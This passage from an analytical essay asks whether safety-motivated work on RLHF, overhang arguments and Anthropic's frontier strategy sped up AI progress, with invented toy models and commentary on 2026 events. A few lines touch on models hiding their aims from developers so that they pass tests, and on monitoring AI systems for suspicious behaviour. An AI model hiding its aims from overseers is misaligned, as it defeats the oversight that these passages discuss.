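| Chance that each system fails | Expected damage if the first failure stops development | Expected damage if development continues |
|---|---|---|
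| 50% | 15.5 | 55.5 |
| 30% | 17.1 | 33.3 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 11.1 |

If the first failure stops development, cutting the chance of failure from 50 to 30 per cent does harm, because companies are then more likely to build the most dangerous system. Cutting it to 10 per cent helps. If development continues regardless, every reduction helps. The climber's case is therefore a warning about half-measures where people would learn from an early accident. Companies did not stop after Sydney, though they might well stop after a disaster that killed thousands.

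Cappelen and colleagues would object that the table stops after three systems, whereas a failure eventually comes if development goes on forever and safety never becomes perfect. They doubt that safety can keep up, because it relies on fallible people and has to be precise, while a powerful system can do great damage by acting almost at random. But failure is certain only if the risk does not fall fast enough. If the chance of failure is 10 per cent for the first system and halves with each later one, the chance that any system ever fails is only about 19 per cent. Delay is also valuable because people can use the time to improve safety or agree on rules. The argument is strongest against a method like RLHF when the method makes systems look safe without lowering the risk from the most capable ones.

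### Automating alignment research

AI systems can now do some alignment research themselves, which raises the same question as RLHF did in 2017. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes an automated researcher that proposes ways to correct a known fault in a model, such as weakness to jailbreaks. The system tries to raise the model's scores on three to five tests of that fault. For jailbreaks, the tests disguise harmful requests in different ways, such as asking the model to play a character. The human researchers withhold another test from the system to find out whether the correction works more widely. They also check that the model has not become worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

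These checks are sensible, but they guard against a loss of capability, while critics of RLHF worry about a gain. RLHF would do well on such checks because Ouyang and colleagues removed most of its initial capability loss, concerned that companies might not adopt a safety method that made their models worse. To find out whether automated research favours safety, researchers would also have to record when a correction makes a model more useful, and measure how much the same automated system could achieve if someone set it to work on a capabilities test.

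Automated research could probably achieve a good deal. A system that proposes a training method, runs an experiment and tries again after seeing the score can work on any target that can be scored, and capabilities research has many of these. The alignment faults that worry people most, such as a model hiding its aims from its developers, are hard to score because a model that hides them well also passes the test. Automation may therefore speed up capabilities research and the correction of familiar faults, while doing less for the problems that led Christiano to RLHF.

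The case for automating alignment research is stronger in one respect than the case for RLHF was. Companies have a commercial reason to automate capabilities research whether or not alignment researchers take part, so holding back would probably slow them very little and would leave safety work at human speed. Alignment researchers could still avoid building general research tools for the companies, use existing systems instead, and put most of their effort into tests for hidden faults, since an automated researcher can only improve what people have found a way to measure.

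## Speeding up now to avoid a jump later

People who built advanced AI for the sake of safety usually accepted that acceleration was a downside, and argued that something else outweighed it. In the overhang argument, acceleration is itself a benefit. An overhang is unused potential, such as idle computing power, that developers could suddenly put to use. If developers pause AI research for some years while chips keep getting cheaper, they can use all the accumulated computing power at once when research resumes, and AI may go from harmless to dangerous in months. If they keep working instead, they use each improvement in chips as it comes, and the same change might take years.

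According to Ngo's *What just happened?*, the idea goes back at least to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, where it was only a background consideration. People later used it as a reason to make rapid progress now.

Defenders of this argument accept that faster progress brings forward the date on which AI reaches a dangerous level. But they think it also lengthens the period just before that date, when systems are strong enough to show the faults that matter but too weak to do irreversible harm. During that period, researchers can study real failures and governments have something concrete to respond to. Defenders think the extra months of this are enough to make up for the earlier date.

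### A toy model

Let capability be

C = H × S × A

where H is the computing power a dollar buys, S is what a developer spends, and A is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability the developer gets from each unit of computing power. All three start at 1, and all the numbers here are invented. Under steady growth H and A each double every two years and S doubles every year, so C quadruples every year. Suppose AI starts to give useful warnings when C is 256 and becomes dangerous when C is 4,096. Steady growth reaches these levels in years 4 and 6, which leaves 24 months of warning.

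Now suppose developers hold spending at its starting level for four years. H and A still quadruple in that time, so C reaches 16 instead of 256. When the restraint ends, investors rush in and spending grows eightfold a year for two years, which brings it back to where steady growth would have put it. C grows sixteenfold a year, reaching 256 in year 5 and 4,096 in year 6. The dangerous level arrives on the same date as before, so the only effect of the restraint is to halve the most useful period, leaving 12 months of warning.

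That is the argument at its strongest, and small changes weaken it:

| Invented case | Warning level | Dangerous level | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Year 4 | Year 6 | 24 |
| Four years of low spending, then a catch-up | Year 5 | Year 6 | 12 |
| The same, but algorithms stall in the low years | Year 5.5 | Year 7 | 18 |
| Steady growth that also draws money into chip factories | Year 3.3 | Year 4.7 | 16 |

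Let g be the number of warning months that faster progress adds for each early month it removes, and let w be the value of one warning month, measured in early months. Faster progress is worthwhile if g × w is greater than 1. Steady growth has 12 fewer early months and 12 more warning months than the simple catch-up, so g is 1, and the trade is good if a warning month is worth more than an early one.

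In the third case, researchers leave the field when money is short, so A does not grow for four years and then grows at its usual rate. Here steady growth loses 18 early months and gains 6 warning months, so it is better only if a warning month is worth more than three early ones.

The fourth case weakens the argument most. Investors impressed by the products pay for chip factories, which take two years to build, and H then doubles every eight months. Compared with the simple catch-up, where a chip boom would begin too late to matter, this path loses 20 early months and gains only 4 late ones, so w has to be above 5. Compared with steady growth and no chip boom, it loses eight months of each kind, and no value of w can make up for that.

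The overhang argument counts only against restraint that ends shortly before the danger begins. If the two levels were much further off, at years 8 and 10 of steady growth, the catch-up would be over before AI reached either of them. Low spending would then leave the warning period unchanged, and if algorithms had stalled, it would also delay the danger by a year.

The argument also counts only against restraint that ends abruptly. If developers agreed after year 4 to no more than double spending each year, C would pass the two levels in years 6 and 8. They would have the full 24 months of warning, and it would start two years later than under steady growth.

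### OpenAI's version

In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which Altman wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff, meaning slow progress from the first AGI to much more powerful systems. His reasons included that an early start would leave less of a computing overhang and might make it easier for laboratories to coordinate. He also wrote that a gradual transition would give the public and policymakers time to understand AI and regulate it.

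In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Scott Alexander guessed at the missing steps in the company's reasoning. He imagined an AI with an IQ of 200, which people could probably handle and learn from, and a later one with an IQ of 1,000, which they might not be able to handle. The aim is to have as much time as possible between the two. If researchers have already found the easy algorithmic improvements, the first AI can become the second only with far more computing power. That would take time, because a developer that has just spent $100 million on computers cannot quickly find $1 billion for the next set, and someone would probably notice a rogue AI placing the order. If the easy improvements are still there, the first AI might find them itself and improve rapidly without anyone noticing.

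Alexander doubted that the plan would work. For it to succeed, faster research has to produce extra time later, that time has to be worth much more than the time lost, and companies and governments have to use it well. The alignment researchers he had spoken to already had as much work as they could handle on existing models. One thought the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

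He also pointed out that a company that wanted society to adapt gradually would release one model and wait until people had learned what they could from it before releasing another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and it planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Yet the company's statement proposed that the most advanced projects agree at some point to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. In the toy model, such a limit prevents the jump without anyone speeding up beforehand.

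### Christiano's "dry tinder"

Christiano used the overhang argument to defend his work on RLHF. He argued that if researchers had avoided the method, people would have underestimated language models for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once people realised their mistake. He also thought it would be much better if the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because developers spending only $1 billion would have more room to scale up quickly.

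He estimated the size of this effect in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), which discusses agents that use a language model to carry out a task one step at a time. He wrote that if companies spent billions on language models but only millions on agents, the agents would be "dry tinder", because a little extra spending could suddenly make AI much more capable. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, and was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He thought a day of technical safety work with very powerful systems was probably worth two days in 2023, and in many cases much more.

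In the toy model's terms, g is 0.5 and w is 2, so the gain equals the loss. Christiano was ambivalent about the general case. He thought agents were an unusually favourable case because people can follow their separate steps, which he considered a large safety advantage. For policy, he expected a later day to be worth considerably more than two earlier ones, which would favour speeding up. Even so, he would have hesitated to accelerate agents for safety's sake, and strongly discouraged others from trying, partly because capabilities researchers would make the same improvements anyway.

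His estimates also imply a limit on the argument, which people who used it often left out. Speeding up every input by one day brings AGI forward by one day, so he reasoned that the average time given back later, across all kinds of progress, must be zero. Neglected areas can give time back because investment in them would otherwise grow quickly later. He thought the figure for software was probably above zero, and that the figures for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing power were "well below 0", meaning that speeding them up loses time now and more time later.

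The main uncertainty is whether faster progress now would slow later growth or speed it up. Christiano gave the example of laboratories buying all the available chips. They get an immediate boost, but the next one has to wait for TSMC to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories. He had heard others argue that progress builds momentum, so accelerating now would accelerate AI further in future, but he thought the previous ten years supported his view. A boom in chip-making would be evidence for the momentum argument.

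### Altman's plans for chip factories

Ngo, who was then at OpenAI, remembers Altman arguing in person in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would relieve a computing overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous amounts of money to build new chip factories, which shocked him because it contradicted the argument more completely than he had thought possible. Even if the two positions conflict, Altman may have believed the argument when he made it.

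The case for hurrying fits badly with building new chip factories. It assumed that hardware would grow at its own slow pace and therefore hold AI back once algorithms had caught up, but new factories speed up that growth. Avoiding an overhang was meant to slow AI progress through the dangerous period. More chips make that progress faster, even if developers use them as soon as they are made, so that none sit idle and there is no overhang in the strict sense.

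A commenter on Ngo's essay offered a better defence, arguing that chip production would have sped up whenever the race began, and that a later race would have sped it up more. That could be true, since a later race could draw on a richer economy and more proven technology. But factories take years to build, so the extra chips might arrive after the period they were supposed to make more dangerous, as they do in the toy model.

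### Ngo's criticism and the reply to it

Ngo complains more broadly that people chose whichever input to AI they wanted to speed up, then assumed that some other input would limit progress later. They used this argument to defend faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness of what AI can do. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limiting factor is always whatever safety-minded people have not yet started working on. He also cites safety-minded people who have worked on getting American visas for AI researchers, and others who are considering a Europe-wide AI project.

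Hardware was the strongest remaining candidate for a limit, but Ngo thinks that case now looks weak. He cites figures showing that AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies' capital spending exceeded the world's investment in oil and gas production. Situational Awareness, an investment fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production. These figures make it hard to treat hardware as fixed, though they do not show how much of the boom came from early progress.

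Ngo's final and, in his view, decisive objection to speeding up is the possibility of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that capabilities soar without any new chips. He does not expect this to happen, but Christiano and other safety researchers take it seriously. If they are right, Ngo argues, scarce hardware would never have slowed progress in the way the case for hurrying assumed.

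By September 2026, there was some evidence that AI was taking over parts of AI research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported that its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, and that agents now handled much of the troubleshooting. People still set the priorities, and had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. AI research was still far from running without people, but this automation makes software a less dependable limit than it seemed in 2023.

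One commenter replied that Ngo had misread the argument. The commenter wrote that everyone had always agreed that working on capabilities now would make an AI-driven explosion start sooner. The claim was that the explosion would then unfold more slowly, because AI systems improving their own software would have fewer chips for experiments. The commenter added that hardware had been the main concern from early on, in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, rather than a fallback, and cited Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects a software-only explosion and has half-jokingly suggested culling the world's AI chips to slow it.

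This reply is right that a software-only explosion does not refute the overhang argument, because the quantity of hardware can still affect how fast the explosion goes. But the reply makes the argument depend even more heavily on early progress not increasing the supply of chips. In the toy model, H is 4 when steady growth reaches the warning level and about 5.7 when the catch-up does, so for a given budget an explosion would have less computing power if progress had been steady. With a chip boom, H is 8 at the warning level, even though AI reaches that level sooner than in either of the other cases.

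The commenter conceded that powerful AI demonstrations might undermine the argument by attracting investment in hardware, but had not worked through the details. Another participant thought it somewhat more likely than not that AI would begin improving itself through software before developers had used up the available computing power. The resulting explosion in capabilities would then probably coincide with the steepest growth in hardware investment, over the next two or three years. That would make earlier efforts to use up the overhang "approximately pessimally timed", though the participant added that the outcome was still uncertain.

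Sam Marks defends Christiano's work on RLHF but not the overhang arguments for it, which he called "bad or half-baked in retrospect". He thought Ngo's point about software showed why. Another commenter, who had once found the overhang argument extremely convincing, now doubts that delaying the boom in language models by four years would have made later progress much faster. Over those four years, Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to double in density about every two years, would have improved hardware by roughly a factor of four.

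## Anthropic: competing at the frontier in order to make it safer

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 after a dispute with its leaders, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Many of them had worked on the scaling laws and GPT-3. They had watched OpenAI, which had a safety mission, take Microsoft's money and race Google. They responded by starting another laboratory, which would have to keep up with OpenAI and Google.

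### The founding case

Anthropic explained its strategy most fully in March 2023, in *Core views on AI safety*. Its leaders said they might prefer AI to transform society over centuries, but they expected rapid progress whatever they did and had to prepare for it.

Their main argument was that safety research needs frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. Examples are debate and Anthropic's own Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone has to produce convincing evidence of it, and Anthropic expected this to require using the models.

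Anthropic argued in a footnote that renting access to another company's model was not enough for a safety group, because researchers who retrain a model or study its internals need to develop one themselves. Researchers could have done some of this work on freely available models, but in 2023 those were well behind the frontier.

Anthropic also said what it would do if safety proved easy, hard or impossible. In the last case, it said, nobody should build very advanced AI, and its own job would be to collect the evidence and sound the alarm. Anthropic thought it should act as though this might be the case until it had good evidence otherwise. But it warned that an impossible problem might look easy until very powerful systems existed. A company that believes this cannot rely on noticing the danger in time, so it needs to decide beforehand what would make it stop.

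Anthropic's leaders said less about how the company would influence others. They hoped other developers would invest more in alignment research if it made models more valuable. They planned to make public commitments that outsiders could check, and to give policymakers research they could use. They later called the broader idea a "race to the top", in which a company that behaves well and succeeds commercially pressures its rivals to behave well too.

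Andy Matuschak, a software designer, found the document unpersuasive. In his notes on it, titled *Anthropic*, he pointed out that the company's founders, funders and employees would all have enormous incentives to accelerate, and that Anthropic had not discussed these incentives or explained why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. Much of the later argument about Anthropic concerns these two omissions.

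Like OpenAI, Anthropic assumed that others would build AGI anyway and that it would be more careful than they would. Both companies also hoped to influence regulation, which Altman had promised to support in his first email to Musk. But the need for frontier models, which had been one team's reason for scaling at OpenAI, was now a major reason for Anthropic to exist. Anthropic also planned to keep its capabilities research mostly secret, which answered Scott Alexander's worry about careless people downloading it better than OpenAI ever had.

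Anthropic's hope that rivals would imitate its good conduct was also new, since OpenAI's founders had wanted to offset Google. This gave Anthropic another reason to stay near the front, because companies are unlikely to imitate one that has fallen far behind.

### Holding back Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, at least five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude more widely only in 2023, when, by its own account, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

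Anthropic's leaders gave up a chance to launch the first popular chatbot, and that chance turned out to be worth a great deal. Their decision is some of the best evidence that they meant what they said. It may also have delayed the rush that ChatGPT later started by several months, though a limited launch by an unknown company might not have started one.

However, Claude may have hurried OpenAI even while Anthropic kept it private. The journalist Karen Hao has reported that OpenAI's leaders released ChatGPT quickly partly because they had heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot. An early Anthropic employee has called Hao an unreliable source on the company, and OpenAI had other reasons to launch. But if Hao is right, Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the acceleration it was meant to prevent, because OpenAI reacted to what it thought Anthropic was about to do.

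Anthropic's reason for waiting to release a model no longer applied once OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic could then release a model of similar quality without showing the public anything very new. The release would still add to the competition, since OpenAI would have another company trying to take its customers.

### The disputed promise about the frontier

Critics say Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not advance the frontier and would release only second-best models. Moskovitz believed it would not advance the frontier. Several employees later described holding back in this way as the company's working priority at the time rather than a commitment.

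Anthropic's public statements were narrower. In *Core views on AI safety*, it said it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it would be careful about demonstrating new capabilities and would make every effort to avoid safety research speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. These statements did not rule out releasing the best model in the world, but a reader who also knew that Anthropic had held back Claude could reasonably have expected it not to release one.

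In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its competitors on most common tests. The company has described later models in similar terms, and critics complain that it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

Nobody has published a written promise that these releases broke, so the harshest charge, that Anthropic broke its word, is unproven. The milder and more convincing charge is that Anthropic benefited when people who feared acceleration gave it money, worked for it or recommended it to others, and seems to have done little to correct what many of them believed. It could have said openly in 2024 that it now thought it had to lead. It had a respectable argument for leading, since a company that sells only second-best models may not earn enough to train the next one. But Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2021, and supporters who would have refused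 to fund or join a company that planned to lead never had the chance to decide.

### The responsible scaling policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, which put into practice the commitments it had announced that March. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities were, and set out the security and safeguards each level required. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause until they were.

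The policy was the most direct answer any of these companies had given about when it would stop. It raised k in the earlier inequality (the chance that a careful group would still have control when it mattered) by committing the group to use that control.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's statement about these recommendations: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

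This argument relies on the replacement premise again, but Anthropic already had less careful rivals when it made the commitment. Anthropic could reply that in 2023 it had reason to hope competitors or governments would adopt similar limits, and that by 2026 they had not. That is a fair reason to abandon a conditional promise, but Anthropic should then have said at the start that the promise depended on what others did, because a commitment to pause is valuable mainly when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage.

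One early employee has said publicly that they would resign over a severe or wilful violation of the policy, and that they wrote down this and other conditions for leaving. A critic asked what could count as a violation if the February change did not. Anthropic had followed its own procedure for amending the policy, so it had not formally violated it. Google's pledge on weapons had the same weakness, since each company could change its own rule and did so when the rule became burdensome.

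Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to represent wider interests. Its members have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concludes from the company's stock-market filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that a special class of shares lets the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust would take over once enough founders had left. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

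This protects the founders from the kind of owner DeepMind's founders had to deal with. It also means hardly anyone else inside the company can stop them. k is high if they are as careful as they say, but if commercial success has changed their judgment, the trust probably won't correct it.

### Progress at twice the earlier pace

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is the fullest outside account of how fast Anthropic is moving. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on training, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

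METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measure was an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the speed-up. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research, though it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

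The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is a weaker guide to messier work.

Even so, a doubling would imply a remarkable change in how researchers work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the algorithms. The growth rate of capability is then the sum of their growth rates. If each had supplied half the growth and computing power kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but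 did not take part in the assessment or see the parts Anthropic removed.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, which makes the pace of algorithmic progress proportional to the square root of each. Without more computing power for experiments, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, she gets four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

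Anthropic's employees informally report a roughly 12-fold gain, which fits surprisingly well, but people are poor judges of such gains. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

METR compared Anthropic's current pace with Anthropic's earlier pace, so the doubling is not an estimate of how much sooner AI will arrive because Anthropic exists. Other companies also use AI to write code and run experiments. But the finding does show that a company founded by people who wanted more time now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year.

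Outsiders cannot fully check any of this. Anthropic gave METR access that METR called unprecedented, then removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is consistent with its policy since 2023 of not publishing capabilities research, and it may well be right, but the public and lawmakers have to take the most important part of the assessment on trust.

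### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, and there are two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling of the pace of progress, meaning as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the baseline rate. Automation must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to continue towards even greater acceleration.

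In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was still below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more hesitant private version of the same report, in which Anthropic wrote that it was plausible the speed-up had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate for that indicator, but "about two" would have been more informative.

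METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. The review also considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. Counting expectations is reasonable because, as Zinner explains, by the time test results show that progress has sped up, the research behind them has already happened. Eight days before the filing, Anthropic had admitted that it had previously failed to notice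 a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders cannot assess a decision based on forecasts they have not seen, and the filing does not specify the models, the amount of acceleration or the date that Anthropic has in mind.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to slow down. It plans to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it records critical development work and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans to do more security research and test more systematically whether its models are aligned, and it will report its progress to outside reviewers. These precautions are useful for a company whose models do much of its research, but under its 2023 plan Anthropic would have stopped if its safeguards fell behind.

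### The stock-market listing and "not a safe AI company"

Anthropic made this announcement in an amendment to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public. It had first filed the statement on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both this danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

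He was more struck by the business plan. As he reads it, Anthropic's core strategy is to "close the loop" by having its AI improve its successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. *Pacing the Frontier*, which hundreds of Anthropic's employees signed, asks for outside evaluators, among other things. He reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will invite these evaluators into the company but will not meet the other requests unless the whole industry does.

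On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei had signed, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's removal of its commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatories.

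The number of signatories is less informative than it looks, since people with such different views cannot all have signed for the same reason. The accusation is largely accurate as a description. In September, Amodei had called on the industry to slow down and had argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Two months later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI building AI.

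Anthropic's defenders argue that if a company can do little good by stopping alone, it can sensibly keep going while asking for a rule that would make everyone stop. They compare this to people who want higher taxes but don't usually pay extra in the meantime. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a taxpayer who waits doesn't make the new law harder to pass, whereas a company that pulls ahead may give its rivals a reason to resist a limit. It also acquires shareholders who will lose money if the limit is strict.

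The day after the statement, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. By the end of the day the market valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. According to Mowshowitz, it had about $131 billion before the sale and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Those funds and the money from the sale would cover only a little over a quarter of that, so Anthropic has to keep growing to meet its commitments. It could still pause, but a pause would now cost far more than it would have when Anthropic removed the promise.

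### What good has Anthropic done?

Anthropic's defenders can point to its large body of published safety research, its safety policies that other companies adopted, and its refusal to give the American government everything it wanted. Some also argue that if everyone worried about AI avoided building it, the people left building it would be less careful, and that this might matter more than a small delay in AI progress. Whether any of this counts in favour of founding the company depends on what would have happened without it.

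Anthropic's research supports the case for competing at the frontier only if it needed a frontier model, would not have been done elsewhere about as soon, and changed how someone builds or tests AI. Its work on methods such as Constitutional AI meets the first condition fairly well, but its early research on the internal workings of neural networks does not. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that some of its team had begun this research on vision models before the company existed, and had then extended it to small language models. The same people could have done much of that at a university or a nonprofit, though probably with less money. Later work on large models is better evidence, since few others had both the models and the wish to publish their flaws.

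The argument that other companies copied Anthropic's safety policy depends heavily on timing. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. All three use tests of a model's dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards it needs. Anthropic probably influenced the other two, because it offered a worked example and they would have looked careless without something like it. But METR had also been promoting the idea, and the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Drafts or testimony showing that rivals began their frameworks in response to Anthropic's would settle the question. It would also help to know whether the frameworks ever delayed a release, since a company can copy a policy without accepting the delays it might require.

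Anthropic's resistance to the government is easier to credit to the company, because it acted alone and was penalized for it. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages other contractors from using its products. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, although a court in California had found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's statements.

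DeepMind's founders wanted a limit on military use that would survive this kind of pressure, and Anthropic has come closer to providing one. But showing that this made the world safer would require evidence that the government did less with AI as a result. Google's April contract with the Pentagon mentions both of Anthropic's concerns, which may reflect Anthropic's influence, but it gives Google no veto. If the Pentagon can get the same service from a more compliant supplier, Anthropic has avoided taking part but changed little else. The dispute did bring the question before the public and the courts, and a different government might treat it as a precedent.

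Anthropic also deserves some credit for giving METR access to its data. METR found Anthropic's February risk report inadequate and its August one too optimistic, and published both criticisms. Few companies invite this kind of public criticism, and Anthropic's causal role is clear here because METR could not have seen the data without its permission.

### Does good conduct spread by competition?

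The "race to the top" works only for good conduct that rivals have a commercial reason to copy. Suppose a testing programme costs a company 1 per cent of its revenue and wins it 2 per cent from customers who value caution. Rivals have a reason to copy it, and may lose customers if they don't. If a three-month pause costs 10 per cent and wins the same 2 per cent, no rival will copy it for commercial reasons, and the company that pauses loses a net 8 per cent. These figures are invented, but the pattern fits what happened. Other companies copied the published frameworks, which were cheap. No other company matched Anthropic's commitment to pause, so a pause could still have cost Anthropic revenue, and it gave up the commitment.

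Even inexpensive safety practices may not last. Once every company has a testing programme, having one no longer attracts customers, so companies will keep theirs only if customers or regulators would punish them for dropping it. Customers and regulators can do that only if they can see what companies are doing, which is a reason to value METR's access to Anthropic and to want the same access at other companies.

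There is little sign that any rival slowed down because Anthropic did. OpenAI launched ChatGPT while Anthropic was holding Claude back. There is more reason to think that rivals sped up. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI or Google might otherwise have earned much of that, which gives both companies a reason to try to win it back with better models. Anthropic was one of the competitors Google had to worry about when its chief executive told DeepMind's staff in August that they needed to accelerate.

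It is much harder to say how much of that speed Anthropic caused. Google and OpenAI were already racing each other and would have continued. Internal messages like those that came out in Musk's lawsuit might show whether executives moved up a release or approved a larger model in response to Anthropic. The 1.4 figure in METR's analysis is weak evidence that Anthropic has recently accelerated more than the industry as a whole, although METR could presumably include only the models that rivals had released. If Anthropic has accelerated more, it is now setting the pace, and its rivals have to decide whether to match it.

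## How much faster AI arrived, and what was gained

Nobody can rerun the years since 2010 without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so estimates of how much safety-minded people sped up AI have to rely on indirect evidence: whether others were doing similar work, how soon they got similar results, and how investment changed after a release.

If two teams work independently, the time between their similar results is roughly how much sooner the first team made the result arrive. Outsiders reproduced GPT-2 within four to seven months, and DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. But the people who reproduced GPT-2 already knew that it worked, and Irving had taken his knowledge of OpenAI's research to DeepMind. Without OpenAI, both results might have taken much longer, so these gaps are closer to a minimum than to an estimate. Investment figures are ambiguous too, because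 spending that rises after a release may have been rising already.

Some of the most important work was not motivated by safety. In the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic wrote that GPT and RLHF had both begun as alignment strategies. Another commenter pointed out that language researchers at Google introduced the transformer. Alec Radford introduced generative pretraining at OpenAI for reasons other than alignment. A commenter who had defended the critic's claim withdrew it after looking into it. Still, Radford worked at a lab founded by people worried about AI, so without OpenAI this step might also have come later.

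Christiano thinks safety researchers should expect to contribute little to total progress, because they are few and are not trying to speed it up. He "wildly" guesses that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days). He puts himself among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. Ngo thinks counting safety researchers is a misleading way to judge their effect. He argues in the discussion of *What just happened?* that people who think clearly enough to take alignment seriously can advance capabilities far more than equally clever researchers who don't.

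### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

In early 2023, Habryka and Christiano estimated ChatGPT's effect. Habryka began by claiming that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of this effect to RLHF. Christiano disputed that attribution, which is a separate question from the size of the effect.

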